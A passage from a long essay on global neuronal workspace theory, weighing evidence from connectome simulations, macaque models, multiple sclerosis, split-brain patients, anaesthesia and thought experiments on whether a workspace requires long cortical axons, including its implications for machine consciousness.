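| Equalised | Yes | Yes | All equal |
| Shuffled | Yes | Yes | Human weights on random links |
| Rewired | No | Yes | Equal in one version, shuffled in another |
| Small-world | No | No | Equal in one version, shuffled in another |

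The small-world networks matched the human connectome only in their overall balance of local clustering and short paths. All the altered networks could ignite, so ignition doesn't require human wiring. But the human connectome ignited at a lower *G* than any of them, so it could sustain activity with weaker long-range connections.

The most informative comparison is with the equalised network, which has the same links as the human connectome. Each region has the same reach in both networks, yet the equalised network needed stronger coupling to ignite. It ignited no more easily than networks with random links and equal weights, so reach can't explain why the human network ignites so easily.

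The explanation seems to be a strongly connected core. To find it, the researchers chose a threshold, added up each region's connection weights and removed any region whose total fell below the threshold. They then recalculated the totals for the remaining regions and repeated the process until no more dropped out. The innermost core is the set of regions left at the highest threshold that doesn't remove them all, which was 0.431 for the human network. At that threshold, a region with a total weight of 0.5 would pass at first, but it would drop out if neighbours supplying 0.4 of that weight were removed, because its total would fall to 0.1.

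The 11 regions in the innermost core were exactly the 11 that ignited first. An unweighted core, which counts links and ignores their strength, contained 53 regions, 42 of which stayed quiet. Some regions also stayed quiet despite having as many connections, or as much total connection weight, as the regions that ignited first. As *G* increased, a region's place in the weighted core accounted for about 87% of the variance in the order of ignition, compared with 69% for total strength, 67% for incoming strength and 39% for outgoing strength.

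This supports a small set of regions with strong mutual connections over hubs in the simple sense of regions with many links. It's less clear that this structure supports broadcast, because a broadcaster needs strong outputs and outgoing strength was the worst predictor. The simulation also had no stimulus and didn't follow activity as it spread, so it shows only where activity can sustain itself, which is one part of what a workspace does.

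The core also doesn't closely match the regions that GNW papers name. It contains the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex on both sides, but it also includes early visual cortex and has no prefrontal region. In two other human connectomes, the early igniters again largely matched the core, but the core contained partly different regions. As with rich clubs, the general pattern is more reliable than the list of regions.

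In the unaltered network, regions joined the ignited set gradually as *G* rose, whereas in the altered networks many joined at once. Castro and colleagues speculate that gradual joining could allow degrees of consciousness. This doesn't strictly conflict with the GNW's claim that entry into the workspace is all-or-nothing. *G* sets how strongly regions influence one another, perhaps as arousal does, and at any given value of *G* a network could still respond to each stimulus in an all-or-nothing way.

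### Sending a signal through the macaque cortex

Deco and colleagues also simulated their lesions without a stimulus. Models of the macaque cortex come closer to simulating perception, because they deliver an input to visual area V1 and follow it towards the prefrontal cortex. They also use tracer data instead of scans.

In *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2018) first simulated a network of 29 areas in which signals either died out or grew out of control. With the long-range excitatory coupling at 34, a pulse in V1 was about 10,000 times weaker by the time it reached area 24c, in the anterior cingulate cortex. At 36, activity grew without limit. The problem came from loops in which areas excited each other. When the feedback connections were deleted, raising the coupling improved transmission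 smoothly.

But about half of the connections between areas are feedback connections, so a realistic model must include them. Strengthening long-range excitation and local inhibition together solved the problem. Excitation carries the signal forward, and inhibition then damps it before it grows out of control. This made the signal that reached area 24c about 100 times stronger.

They also built a version with 2,000 spiking neurons in each area. As they increased the input to V1, activity appeared first in the occipital lobe and then in the temporal lobe. Parietal and prefrontal areas responded only above a threshold, with several prefrontal areas becoming active together. Joglekar and colleagues compare this to ignition. They then changed the wiring in two ways:

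- When they deleted all feedback connections, activity stayed mostly in the occipital and temporal lobes, and even a strong input failed to reach the prefrontal cortex.
- When they kept every link but shuffled the strengths, the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes responded in much the same way, and the threshold disappeared.

Feedback thus made the first model unstable but helped the signal reach prefrontal cortex in the second, where stronger inhibition kept the loops stable. However, removing feedback is a drastic intervention because it takes away about half of the connections and much of the excitation they supply. A stricter test would compare this with removing the same amount of excitation from other pathways.

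Shuffling avoids this objection because it leaves the set of links intact. As in the human model, links with the same reach produced different behaviour once their strengths changed. In the simpler model, removing the weakest half of the connections hardly changed transmission. The number of links would therefore be a poor guide to which areas a signal can activate.

These results do not show that the connections have to be long. In the spiking model, distance sets only the delay, so short fibres with the same weights and delays would give the same results. The results support a role for loops with a particular pattern of connection strengths, and a large brain uses long axons to build such loops.

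The model's way of passing signals along may also remove a feature of real cortex, where activity tends to last longer in areas higher in the hierarchy. According to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* (2025), this gradient disappears when a model uses Joglekar and colleagues' combination of strong excitation and inhibition. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, which simulates macaque visual cortex with separate layers, found that activity spread stably with a related balance, in which the connections between areas were moderately strong onto excitatory neurons and stronger onto inhibitory ones.

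Neither spiking model shows broadcast. Joglekar and colleagues stimulated one sense at a time, so different contents never competed, and input to touch areas activated a different set of areas than input to V1 did.

### Same connections, different receptors

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh, Dehaene and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, simulated a monkey trying to detect a faint stimulus. The model has 40 areas, each with two groups of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. A stimulus drives V1 for 50 milliseconds, and the model counts as having detected it if area 9/46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, stays active afterwards.

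With the same stimulus, random noise determined whether a trial was a hit or a miss. V1 responded similarly in both cases, but after about 200 milliseconds the frontal and parietal areas either settled at around 40 spikes a second or fell back to about 5. A simplified version of the model explains this with a low and a high stable state and an unstable point between them. The stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb. If activity has passed the unstable point when the stimulus ends, it continues to the high state. Otherwise, it falls back to the low one.

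About 17 areas showed this all-or-nothing behaviour, although the authors had tuned the model only to make area 9/46d show it. The connectome determined which other areas did. Most of these areas are frontal or parietal, so the result supports the GNW account of which regions form the workspace better than Castro and colleagues' core does.

In the model, the response to a strong stimulus also depended on how long-range connections affected their targets. A connection can excite its target through fast AMPA receptors or slower NMDA receptors, and it can act on excitatory or inhibitory neurons. Different mixtures produced a brief response that faded, sustained activity across the whole cortex, or sustained activity only in association areas. Only the last resembles the experimental results. It occurred when forward connections acted mainly on excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors, while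 feedback connections acted on both kinds of neuron and relied more on NMDA receptors.

The share of local excitation supplied by NMDA receptors also mattered. At 20%, the active areas fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes a second. At 80%, they fired at 40, and at 100%, they no longer had two stable states.

The model also implied that the NMDA share of excitatory receptors should fall from sensory areas to association areas, whereas some work on working memory had suggested the opposite. Klatzmann and colleagues compared this prediction with receptor measurements from 109 regions of macaque cortex and found a strong correlation in the predicted direction (*r* = −0.81). This supports the model's account of how signals travel and persist, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the persistent activity is conscious.

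Two cortices with identical axons could therefore differ in whether they ignite, and one of them could ignite everywhere at once. That second possibility counts against the view that reach is enough, because nothing is selected when every area is active. But the study doesn't specifically support a role for cells in layers 2 and 3, because its model has no layers. It uses the share of upper-layer cells only to estimate the degree to which each pathway is feedforward or feedback.

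### Damaged white matter

Multiple sclerosis is a rough human counterpart to these experiments. The immune system attacks the fatty sheath around axons, which slows or blocks their signals, and much of the damage is in white matter.

Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues (2009), in *White matter damage impairs access to consciousness in multiple sclerosis*, tested 18 patients at the first clinical stage of the disease and 18 matched healthy people. They flashed a digit and then a mask that could hide it. As the gap between the two grows, the digit abruptly becomes visible, and they estimated the gap at which this happened for each person. Patients needed a longer gap than the healthy people. Among the patients, this threshold was higher in those with more damage to the white matter of the right prefrontal cortex and to a tract between the occipital and frontal lobes.

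In an earlier experiment on early multiple sclerosis, patients had a higher threshold for seeing masked numbers, but the numbers they couldn't see still affected their responses to a later, visible number as much as they did in healthy people. This makes poor eyesight a less likely explanation for the higher threshold. It also fits the GNW, which predicts that the threshold for seeing can rise while much of the unconscious processing survives.

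A larger study, *Delayed access to conscious processing in multiple sclerosis*, compared 30 patients with 34 healthy people, using masks that followed the target by 8 to 150 milliseconds. Patients again became conscious of the target later. The delay was related to poorer white matter in the corpus callosum and a weaker connection between the right insula and the primary visual areas, but not to measures of the retina or the optic tract. But patients had less brain activity than healthy people during unconscious processing, while the groups did not differ during conscious processing, so some of the delay could come from a weaker signal before it reached the workspace. The link between the insula and primary visual cortex also has no special role in the GNW, so this finding is better evidence for long connections in general than for the theory's own network.

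These effects are also small compared with the expected effects of losing the workspace. People with multiple sclerosis see a masked digit slightly later, but they are awake and aware. *Different diseases, same circuits*, a 2025 review, notes that the disease rarely causes coma, perhaps because its patchy lesions tend to leave the surrounding tracts intact. It describes two patients whose first symptom was coma and who fully recovered. Both had lesions on both sides in deep white matter, the corpus callosum and the pons, but nobody had measured whether their damage was worse than that of patients who stayed awake. Partial damage therefore shows that the speed and quality of long connections affect conscious access, but not how many a workspace needs.

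In 2020, Lucie Berkovitch and colleagues looked for the same relationship in psychosis. Medicom's *Disrupted conscious access linked to altered brain connectivity in psychosis* says they studied 97 people, made up of 46 healthy volunteers, 25 people with schizophrenia and 26 with bipolar disorder, 17 of whom had a history of psychosis. Neuroscience News' *Psychosis Symptoms Linked to Impaired Information Spread in the Brain* reports that people with psychosis had higher thresholds for conscious perception. Across the whole sample, people with better-connected long-distance tracts had lower thresholds.

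A correlation across patients and healthy people can arise simply because patients differ on both measures, and medication or attention could affect the threshold independently of the tracts. CEA's *Psychotic symptoms are linked with poor diffusion of information in the brain*, from the researchers' own institute, therefore goes too far in treating the correlation as confirmation that long-distance connections are crucial to conscious access.

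The higher threshold in schizophrenia looks real. *The neural correlates of the visual consciousness* found that the threshold was about 1.2 standard deviations higher on average in 15 people with schizophrenia than in 19 healthy people (*t* = 3.37). Near the threshold, the patients also failed to activate a large network that the healthy people activated. This shows that less activity spread through the patients' brains, but not that damaged axons were the cause.

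### Cutting the corpus callosum

A cleaner test comes from patients whose corpus callosum, the bundle of axons connecting the hemispheres, was cut to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In classic experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, these patients could name an object shown on the right of their visual field but usually not one shown on the left, although their left hand could pick it out by touch. The left half of the visual field projects to the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so information about the object reached the processors guiding the left hand but usually not those producing speech.

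The effects of split-brain surgery are strong evidence that long axons determine where content can go, but weaker evidence that consciousness depends on them, because patients remain awake and behave almost normally in daily life. Under GNW theory, each hemisphere may now have its own workspace, or a single workspace may have lost some of its processors. The results fit both interpretations.

Later work suggests the division is less complete. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients. Both could report whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where, by answering aloud or with either hand. But they couldn't compare two objects on opposite sides of the visual field. Simple information seems to have crossed by some other route, perhaps beneath the cortex, while detailed visual content did not.

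A small part of the callosum may be enough to avoid the division altogether. Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) that activity stayed coordinated across the hemispheres when surgeons had left some fibres at the back. This suggests that having axons that reach far enough matters more than having many of them. The cortex may need only a few direct connections between the hemispheres if it can distribute the signal further on each side. The result also fits Joglekar and colleagues' finding that a network can lose many of its weakest links with little effect.

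### Connectivity in the adversarial collaboration

The GNW also predicts that if long connections carry a conscious content in healthy brains, the areas that represent it should synchronise with the prefrontal cortex while the person perceives it.

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) compared responses to visible words and words hidden by masks in ten epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The hidden words affected 24% of the 176 recording sites, and the visible words affected 69%. In the frontal lobe, the hidden words affected 6 of 19 sites and the visible words affected 18. Visible words also increased synchrony between distant sites, mainly at 13 to 30 cycles a second, and made the past activity of one site more useful for predicting another's. But the visible words had no mask after them, so the two conditions differed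 in what the patients were shown as well as in what they consciously saw. The patients could also do the task only when the words were visible.

Melloni and colleagues' plan for an adversarial collaboration contrasts the predictions of the GNW and integrated information theory (IIT). When someone sees a face, the GNW predicts more synchrony between the face-selective area and the prefrontal cortex. IIT predicts more synchrony between the face-selective area and early visual cortex, lasting as long as the experience. Each theory predicts its pattern whether or not the face matters to the task.

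In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*, reporting its experiments on 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time. The consortium found synchrony involving both frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were looking at, though the frontal part was clearer on some measures than others. It did not find the lasting synchrony within posterior cortex that IIT predicted.

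The GNW's predictions about connectivity held up better than some of its others. The theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite again when an image disappeared, but it mostly did not. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of the image, which matters for broadcast because content that reaches every processor should be detectable there.

In a reply published with the results, Dehaene stressed that the prefrontal cortex had shown a short burst of content-specific activity and a brief increase in its connectivity with face- and place-selective areas. He argued that only the GNW had predicted this. Supporters of the GNW can also point out that the protocol predicted ignition at an image's disappearance only if the person consciously noticed the disappearance. This reading is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to refute unless an experiment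 checks what people noticed.

The connectivity result supports communication between distant areas, but it is not evidence that particular axons carry the signals. Two cortical areas can synchronise because axons connect them directly, because a third area relays signals between them, or because the thalamus drives both. Participants also saw every image in this experiment, so synchrony could accompany visual processing in general.

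### Anaesthesia without cutting anything

General anaesthetics are the opposite case to surgery, because they remove consciousness but leave the axons in place. In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Andrea Luppi and colleagues combined brain imaging with anaesthesia in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. The European Animal Research Association describes the work in *Study in four mammal species reveals how the brain restores consciousness*.

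In all four species, different anaesthetics reduced how much information brain regions integrated with one another and made activity harder to steer from one pattern to another. Stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques with an electrode woke the animals and reversed both changes. A related study, *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, found that local activity became isolated from the rest of the brain under anaesthesia, and that stimulating the centromedian nucleus of the thalamus restored arousal and responsiveness in macaques.

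An anaesthetised macaque has the same connectome as when it was awake, and so the same anatomical reach. If reach were enough for a workspace to operate, the workspace should still operate under anaesthesia. One could reply that an axon confers reach only when it can influence its target, and that anaesthetics prevent this. But reach would then depend on the state of the neurons, and a map of the wiring alone could not show whether a brain has it.

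Luppi and colleagues' simulations combined each species' wiring with regional differences in gene activity, and both affected how well the simulated brains integrated information. In the real brains, integration broke down most in regions with a particular pattern of activity in the parvalbumin gene. Parvalbumin marks a class of inhibitory neurons whose axons are mostly short. This suggests, as the macaque models do, that long-range communication depends on local inhibition as well as on long axons.

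### The thalamus as carrier or gate

Stimulating the thalamus can restore communication across the cortex, so the thalamus might carry the broadcast itself, relaying content from one cortical area to others. Or it might act as a gate, controlling whether cortical areas can share content over their own connections.

Recordings from the human thalamus suggest that it plays a larger role in conscious perception than GNW accounts usually give it. For *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop* (2025), Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five patients as the patients tried to detect faint images. Activity related to seeing the image was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in its ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. Slow rhythms in the intralaminar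 and medial nuclei also drove brief synchrony between the thalamus and prefrontal cortex.

The study had only five patients, and an earlier signal does not necessarily cause a later one. The comparison also included only one part of the cortex, so visual or parietal areas might have become active before the thalamus. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the prefrontal cortex starts the process and the thalamus only supports it.

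The evidence fits the thalamus controlling whether a broadcast happens better than it fits the thalamus carrying the broadcast's content. Thalamic activity differs between seen and unseen images, which shows that the thalamus has information about whether someone saw something, but not that it has the content a broadcast must deliver. Electrically stimulating the thalamus wakes a macaque without supplying any particular content. To test whether the thalamus carries the broadcast, researchers could show people different images at the threshold of visibility and check whether thalamic activity distinguishes a face from a house, and whether disrupting that activity stops the information from reaching other areas.

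The macaque models show that a simulated cortex can ignite without a thalamus. But Klatzmann and colleagues gave their model a vigilance signal, and the model's sustained activity ended when they removed the signal. In a real brain, the thalamus and brain stem could supply this signal. Cortical axons would then carry the content only while a system below the cortex enabled them to.

If the thalamus turns out to carry content, broadcast would still use long axons, but they would run from the cortex to the thalamus and back. The cortical cells sending them would be mainly in layers 5 and 6. The 1998 proposal would then have placed the workspace in the wrong cells, though the psychological theory could stay as it was.

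## Whether the theory needs the neurons, their role or only their reach

Locating the workspace in the thalamus instead of the cortex would leave the psychological theory intact. It is harder to judge whether a crow, which has no six-layered cortex, or a computer, which has no neurons, could have a workspace. That depends on what long axons contribute to one.

### Three readings of the theory

On the anatomical reading, a workspace must consist of cortical neurons with long axons, or of something physically like them. On the role reading, a workspace is whatever selects content and broadcasts it, which the brain does with long axons. On the reach reading, a system is a workspace if every part can influence every other part, whatever content is sent.

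Three conditions make the differences exact:

- *R*: every processor can influence every other, directly or through relays.
- *B*: the system selects a content and sends it to all or most of its processors.
- *N*: cortical neurons with long axons, or parts of the same physical kind, do the selecting and sending.

The anatomical reading requires *B* and *N*, the role reading requires only *B*, and the reach reading requires only *R*. A system can't broadcast to processors it has no path to, so a system that meets *B* will normally also meet *R*. The anatomical reading is therefore the strictest and the reach reading the most permissive. The three readings differ on systems that broadcast without the right neurons and on systems that have full reach but don't broadcast.

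"The same physical kind" is vague. It could mean only pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, any neuron with a long axon, or any living cell. Evidence against one of these readings may not count against the others.

Few people defend the anatomical reading outright, but it is easy to adopt by accident. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, which discusses small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue, describes the theory as requiring global availability of information, "i.e. neuronal workspace through long-range cortico-cortical fibers". The "i.e." turns a hypothesis about how the human brain makes information available into part of the definition. A researcher who accepted that definition would check an organoid for these fibres rather than for the broadcast that the role reading requires.

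Nobody seems committed to the view that the theory needs only the neurons' reach, either. People come close to it when they infer a workspace from a map of hubs or dense connections. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject it, since they contrast the workspace with designs in which modules exchange information in pairs.

### The GNW authors on cells and machines

Dehaene and his co-authors have favoured the role reading for years. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) give the example of a driver who notices that the fuel light is on. The driver can talk about the light, remember it and look for a petrol station. Within the car, the signal stays isolated, so the engine burns fuel as before and the car passes petrol stations that its own satellite map may show.

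"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" proposes that consciousness results from two kinds of computation carried out by the brain's hardware. The first is global availability, the selection of information for broadcast, and the second is self-monitoring, a system's ability to track its own processing, for instance by noticing an error. Only global availability defines a workspace. The paper argues that a car with both would behave as though it were conscious of its low-fuel light.

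Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) call their account of consciousness "resolutely computational". They add that a quantity of information can't define consciousness unless one also considers what the information is and how deeply the system processes it. They were arguing against integrated information theory, but their point also counts against the view that the theory needs only the neurons' reach, because a system's reach stays the same whatever it processes.

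Seven researchers, including Olivia Carter, Ned Block and Christof Koch, objected in a letter to *Science* that neither computation is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider replied that the seven had assumed what they had to prove. They wrote that people should be prepared to accept that machines may be conscious once the machines share enough features with conscious processing in humans, but they didn't specify how many features would be enough.

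In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache define conscious processing as a function that temporarily selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all receiving processors. They call the network of long-axon neurons "a neuronal implementation". The language model they were discussing has a candidate workspace made of patterns across ordinary units, with no units reserved for it. They think the brain's physical constraints, which differ from a computer's, probably favoured the evolution of dedicated cells with long axons, but they consider such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing.

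Even the brain may not have dedicated workspace cells. Dehaene and Naccache note tentative evidence from prefrontal recordings that the same neurons carry different contents as overlapping patterns. If conscious and unconscious contents shared cells, "workspace neuron" would describe what a cell was doing at a given moment, and anatomists couldn't find the workspace by sorting cells into types. The original hypothesis predicts that researchers can trace conscious contents at least partly to specific cells, so recordings from many neurons could undermine the anatomical reading without any evidence from machines.

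Loops through the cortex and thalamus keep the brain's workspace active. Dehaene and Naccache call the near absence of such self-driven activity in language models a key difference. So although they treat the long axon as a detail of implementation, they may count the sustained activity it supports as part of what a workspace does.

### An argument for doing without the axons

The case for the role reading has three premises:

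1. A workspace is whatever selects content and broadcasts it.
2. Long axons contribute to this only by making selected content available to distant processors.
3. Something other than long axons can make selected content available to distant processors.

It follows that a workspace doesn't need long axons.

The first premise applies a general view called computational functionalism. Palminteri and Wu (2026) explain in *Beyond computational equivalence* that this view defines a cognitive process by the operations that turn inputs into outputs, whether neurons, transistors or pencils on paper carry them out. They accept the view and agree that sharing the right computation can be a sufficient reason to call a machine conscious. But nobody knows for certain which computation is right, because researchers have to infer it from human behaviour.

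Palminteri and Wu prefer to attribute consciousness to a system when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. Researchers could then study a machine without first settling what a workspace is. This avoids the dispute over the axons but doesn't resolve it, since two systems might behave alike even if only one contains a workspace.

### What the experiments hold constant

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a harder problem for the first premise in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Global workspace theory is supported mainly by experiments that compare conscious with unconscious processing in people. These comparisons can reveal only what differs between the two, so they miss any condition present in both. Similarly, someone who studied only the lamps in one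 house would learn that a lamp lights up when its switch is on, but might never learn that it also needs a power station.

Long axons are one of these constant conditions. A viewer who sees a flashed word on one trial and misses it on the next has the same axons both times. Comparing the two trials can't show whether consciousness requires long axons, living cells or a body. Split-brain surgery and multiple sclerosis do change the axons, but the patients are still alive and keep most of their long connections.

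This objection is stronger against claims about experience than against claims about access. Researchers can test whether a content is available for reasoning, speech and action, and if it is, no hidden condition can change that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it uncontroversial that an artificial system meeting their conditions for a workspace would have access consciousness. Butlin and colleagues' doubt is about phenomenal consciousness.

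Dehaene, Lau and Kouider have some evidence about experience. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate objects that they report not seeing. They can't report the objects or judge how well they are doing, and they also lack the experience of seeing. Global availability, self-monitoring and experience thus disappear together. But this is another comparison among human brains, so it doesn't rule out a background condition that all human brains share.

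Butlin and colleagues point out that we can take this possibility seriously without knowing what the condition is. They mention several candidates, including particular kinds of module, such as those for emotion or for sensing the state of the body. None of this favours long axons over the other candidates. The objection should lower confidence that a workspace is enough for experience, but it gives little support to the anatomical reading.

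### What else the neurons do

The second premise leaves out much of what long-axon neurons do in the GNW's own models. Besides delivering content to distant processors, they suppress competing processors and help sustain a content after the stimulus has gone. A substitute that only delivered content would do neither.

A defender of the role reading can add these jobs to the role, so that the workspace is whatever selects a content, holds back its competitors, sustains it and broadcasts it. The argument still works, but fewer substitutes will satisfy the third premise. If the defender added every detail of how neurons do these jobs, only neurons could fill the role, and the role reading would become the anatomical one.

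Theorists who agree that the role matters still disagree about what it includes.

| Part of the role? | Dehaene and Naccache | Butlin and colleagues' summary of the theory | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broadcast to every processor | Yes | Yes | No, a wide range is enough |
| All-or-none entry | Expected | Not listed | No |
| Current content affects what enters next | Yes, by taking up capacity | Yes | Yes |

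Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use two tests to decide which features belong in the theory, one of which is whether a feature explains why consciousness is useful. They list four benefits of consciousness: picking out important information, keeping it coherent, coordinating different processors and correcting errors. They see no reason why any of these would require the sudden, nonlinear activation found in human ignition.

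Their other test is to imagine a conscious person and change one feature. If someone's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, they argue, that person would still be conscious, and of far more. They conclude that limited capacity isn't essential. Similarly, adding a module that could send information to the workspace but receive nothing back wouldn't end anyone's consciousness, so broadcast needn't reach every module.

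These thought experiments tend to favour a short list of requirements because one small change rarely seems enough to end a person's consciousness. Yet a long enough series of small changes could remove everything. In the memory example, a workspace with room for everything its processors produced would exclude nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that attention could still operate in a workspace of any size, and it could if the system kept ranking and combining the contents. Otherwise, the role reading would come close to the reach reading.

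### Whether anything else can fill the role

Butlin and colleagues describe two biological objections that bear on the third premise. Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith suggest that conscious states in animals may have functional roles so fine-grained that current computer hardware can't reproduce them. Anil Seth and Ned Block suggest that consciousness may need living cells for some reason beyond the functions those cells carry out.

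Cao and Godfrey-Smith accept that function matters but dispute how roughly one can describe it. Klatzmann and colleagues' macaque model gives their objection some support, because ignition in the model depended on the mixture of receptors. But the receptors mattered because of how they affected activity, and a system built from other parts might produce the same effect. To block the argument, a critic would have to find a detail that selection or broadcast depends on and that no substitute could supply.

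Dehaene and Naccache are impatient with the idea that only biological brains could be conscious. They suspect that it often rests on an unstated belief in a "je ne sais quoi" that no machine could have, however closely it matched the brain's computations. This criticism is fair when someone can't say what the missing ingredient is, but less fair when they propose a specific biological process and explain what it contributes. Even if consciousness does require living cells, it may not require long axons, since neurons with short axons are also alive.

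Integrated information theory leads to a different objection. It measures consciousness by all the possible cause-and-effect interactions among a system's parts (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022, *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*). Two systems could therefore perform the same role and differ in consciousness. Someone persuaded by this has a reason to give up global workspace theory, and it would be odd for them to keep it and add a requirement for long axons.

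The argument works as an account of what a workspace is if the substitute performs the whole role. It doesn't show that any existing machine does so, or that a human brain could function without long axons, which may be the only practical way to build a large workspace out of neurons.

### Replacing long axons with short relays

To compare the readings, it helps to look at cases where the neurons, the role and the reach come apart.

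| Case | Long cortical axons | Selection and broadcast | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of short relays | No | Yes, if the timing holds | Yes |
| Every neuron replays a recording | Yes | No | On the wiring map only |
| Generalised seizure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crow | Long axons, but no six-layered cortex | Possibly | Probably, through hubs |

Suppose that surgeons replaced every long axon in a person's brain with a chain of neurons whose axons were 5 mm long, about the average length in the macaque. Signals could still get everywhere, so the brain would have the same reach as before. But a 100 mm route would now need 20 axons instead of one, with 19 extra synapses. If signals travel at 5 metres a second, the original trip took 20 milliseconds. If each extra synapse adds 5 milliseconds, the new trip takes

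20 + 19 × 5 = 115 milliseconds.

A round trip would take 230 milliseconds instead of 40. In the 2005 simulation, ignition lasted only 200 to 300 milliseconds, so a signal might complete just one loop. Some signals would also be lost. If each of 19 extra synapses passed on a signal 95% of the time, only 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, of signals would get through a single chain, though parallel chains could make up for these losses.

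The workspace depends more on the relative timing of signals than on their speed. If every process in the brain slowed down by the same factor, signals would still arrive in the right order and the person would think the same way, only more slowly. But if only the long-range axons slowed down, feedback could arrive too late to sustain the activity it supports. The axons would still reach all the same areas, yet the workspace might not function, which counts against the view that the theory needs only their reach.

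Now suppose the surgeons also corrected the timing. The person could still hear their name at a party, repeat it and remember it later. They would still have a workspace on the role reading, but not on an anatomical reading that requires long axons. It is hard to accept that they would have lost it when they could do everything they did before, especially since real brains probably use relays already, as between the hippocampus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A defender could reply that a chain of neurons is the same kind of thing as one long neuron, but then axon length no longer matters.

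### Zuboff's scattered brain

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff took such substitutions much further in *The Story of a Brain* (1981). He imagines a young man whose body is rotting away. His friends keep his brain in a bath of nutrients and stimulate it to produce the firing patterns of pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The friends plan to join the halves with wires, until someone points out that signals in the wires would arrive slightly late while the rest of the brain kept its normal timing. Radio would cause the same delay. They decide instead to fit each half with a device that supplies the impulses it would have received from the other half, at the right moments.

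Neither half now affects the other. The friends reason that the halves needn't be in the same laboratory, or even run on the same day. Over ten centuries, their successors divide the brain further until each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, who makes sure it fires on schedule. A doubter called Cassander warns that each abandoned condition might have been essential. Later doubters repeat the warning, but hardly anyone listens.

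Eventually an attendant named Spoilar realizes that if a neuron's position and connections don't matter, one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others of its type. If timing doesn't matter either, each would need to fire only once to produce every possible experience, and neurons in ordinary heads fire all the time. The project collapses because its theory implies that almost any brain contains everybody's experiences. So something besides the firing of the right neurons must matter.

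Gidon and colleagues turned the story into a thought experiment. A participant sees a green light and presses a button while a machine records every impulse in her brain. The machine then replays the recording, overriding each neuron's natural inputs and forcing it to fire as it did before. She presses the button again, because the machine also drives her motor neurons. Next, the experimenters block all her synapses. Finally, surgeons remove her visual cortex, and they could keep cutting until her neurons were scattered across the world.

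According to Gidon and colleagues, the GNW does not inherently rule out consciousness in the scattered brain, because the machine could reproduce the patterns of ignition and broadcast exactly. Integrated information theory, by contrast, implies that the person loses consciousness at the first replay, when her neurons stop affecting one another.

Their conclusion about the GNW holds if broadcast is just a pattern of activity. But Dehaene and Naccache describe broadcast as sending information so that any processor can read it and act on it. Suppose the experimenters changed the activity in the visual cortex from green to red halfway through the replay. In an ordinary brain, this could change what the participant reports. In the replay, her speech and movement areas would continue as they did for green, because the machine forces them to follow the recording. Neither the new content nor the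 old was ever available to those areas. On the role reading, the workspace is therefore gone at the first replay, even though every neuron and axon is still in place.

The idea of availability included a requirement for cause and effect from the start, because a workspace does its job by letting processors act on one another. Gidon and colleagues wonder whether theorists would add this requirement only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. They compare the brain with the heart, which would go on pumping blood if a machine replayed the activity of its cells. The heart could still do its job during a replay because that job is to act on blood, but a replay in the brain would prevent processors from acting on one another.

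The replay, like anaesthesia, leaves the wiring unchanged, so it counts against the reach reading if reach depends only on wiring. The role reading has the uncomfortable consequence that a brain scattered across several laboratories could still have a workspace if its links were fast enough, since wires or radio would keep the activity of each half dependent on the other. The story gives no reason why distance should matter once the timing is right, though some people will take this consequence as a reason to prefer the anatomical reading.

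### Seizures

A generalised seizure involves abnormal rhythmic activity in networks in both hemispheres. In an absence seizure, a type most common in children, the child typically stops, stares and does not respond for several seconds, then carries on as if nothing had happened. The child's long axons are intact and activity has spread widely, but awareness is absent or severely reduced.

Long-distance synchrony can increase as people lose awareness. Marie Arthuis, Fabrice Bartolomei and colleagues reported in 2009 that temporal lobe seizures that impaired consciousness involved more synchrony between the thalamus and parietal cortex than those that didn't. These seizures start in one part of the brain but, like generalised seizures, they show that activity can spread widely without awareness. Bartolomei and Naccache suggested in 2011 that excessive synchrony keeps the workspace from forming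 the varied states it needs to represent conscious content.

Widespread activity can fail to broadcast information. Suppose a person is looking at one of eight equally likely pictures. Identifying the picture takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A distant processor can receive all 3 bits if each picture produces a different pattern of activity, but it receives 0 bits if the same rhythm arrives whichever picture is on the screen, however strong or widespread that rhythm is.

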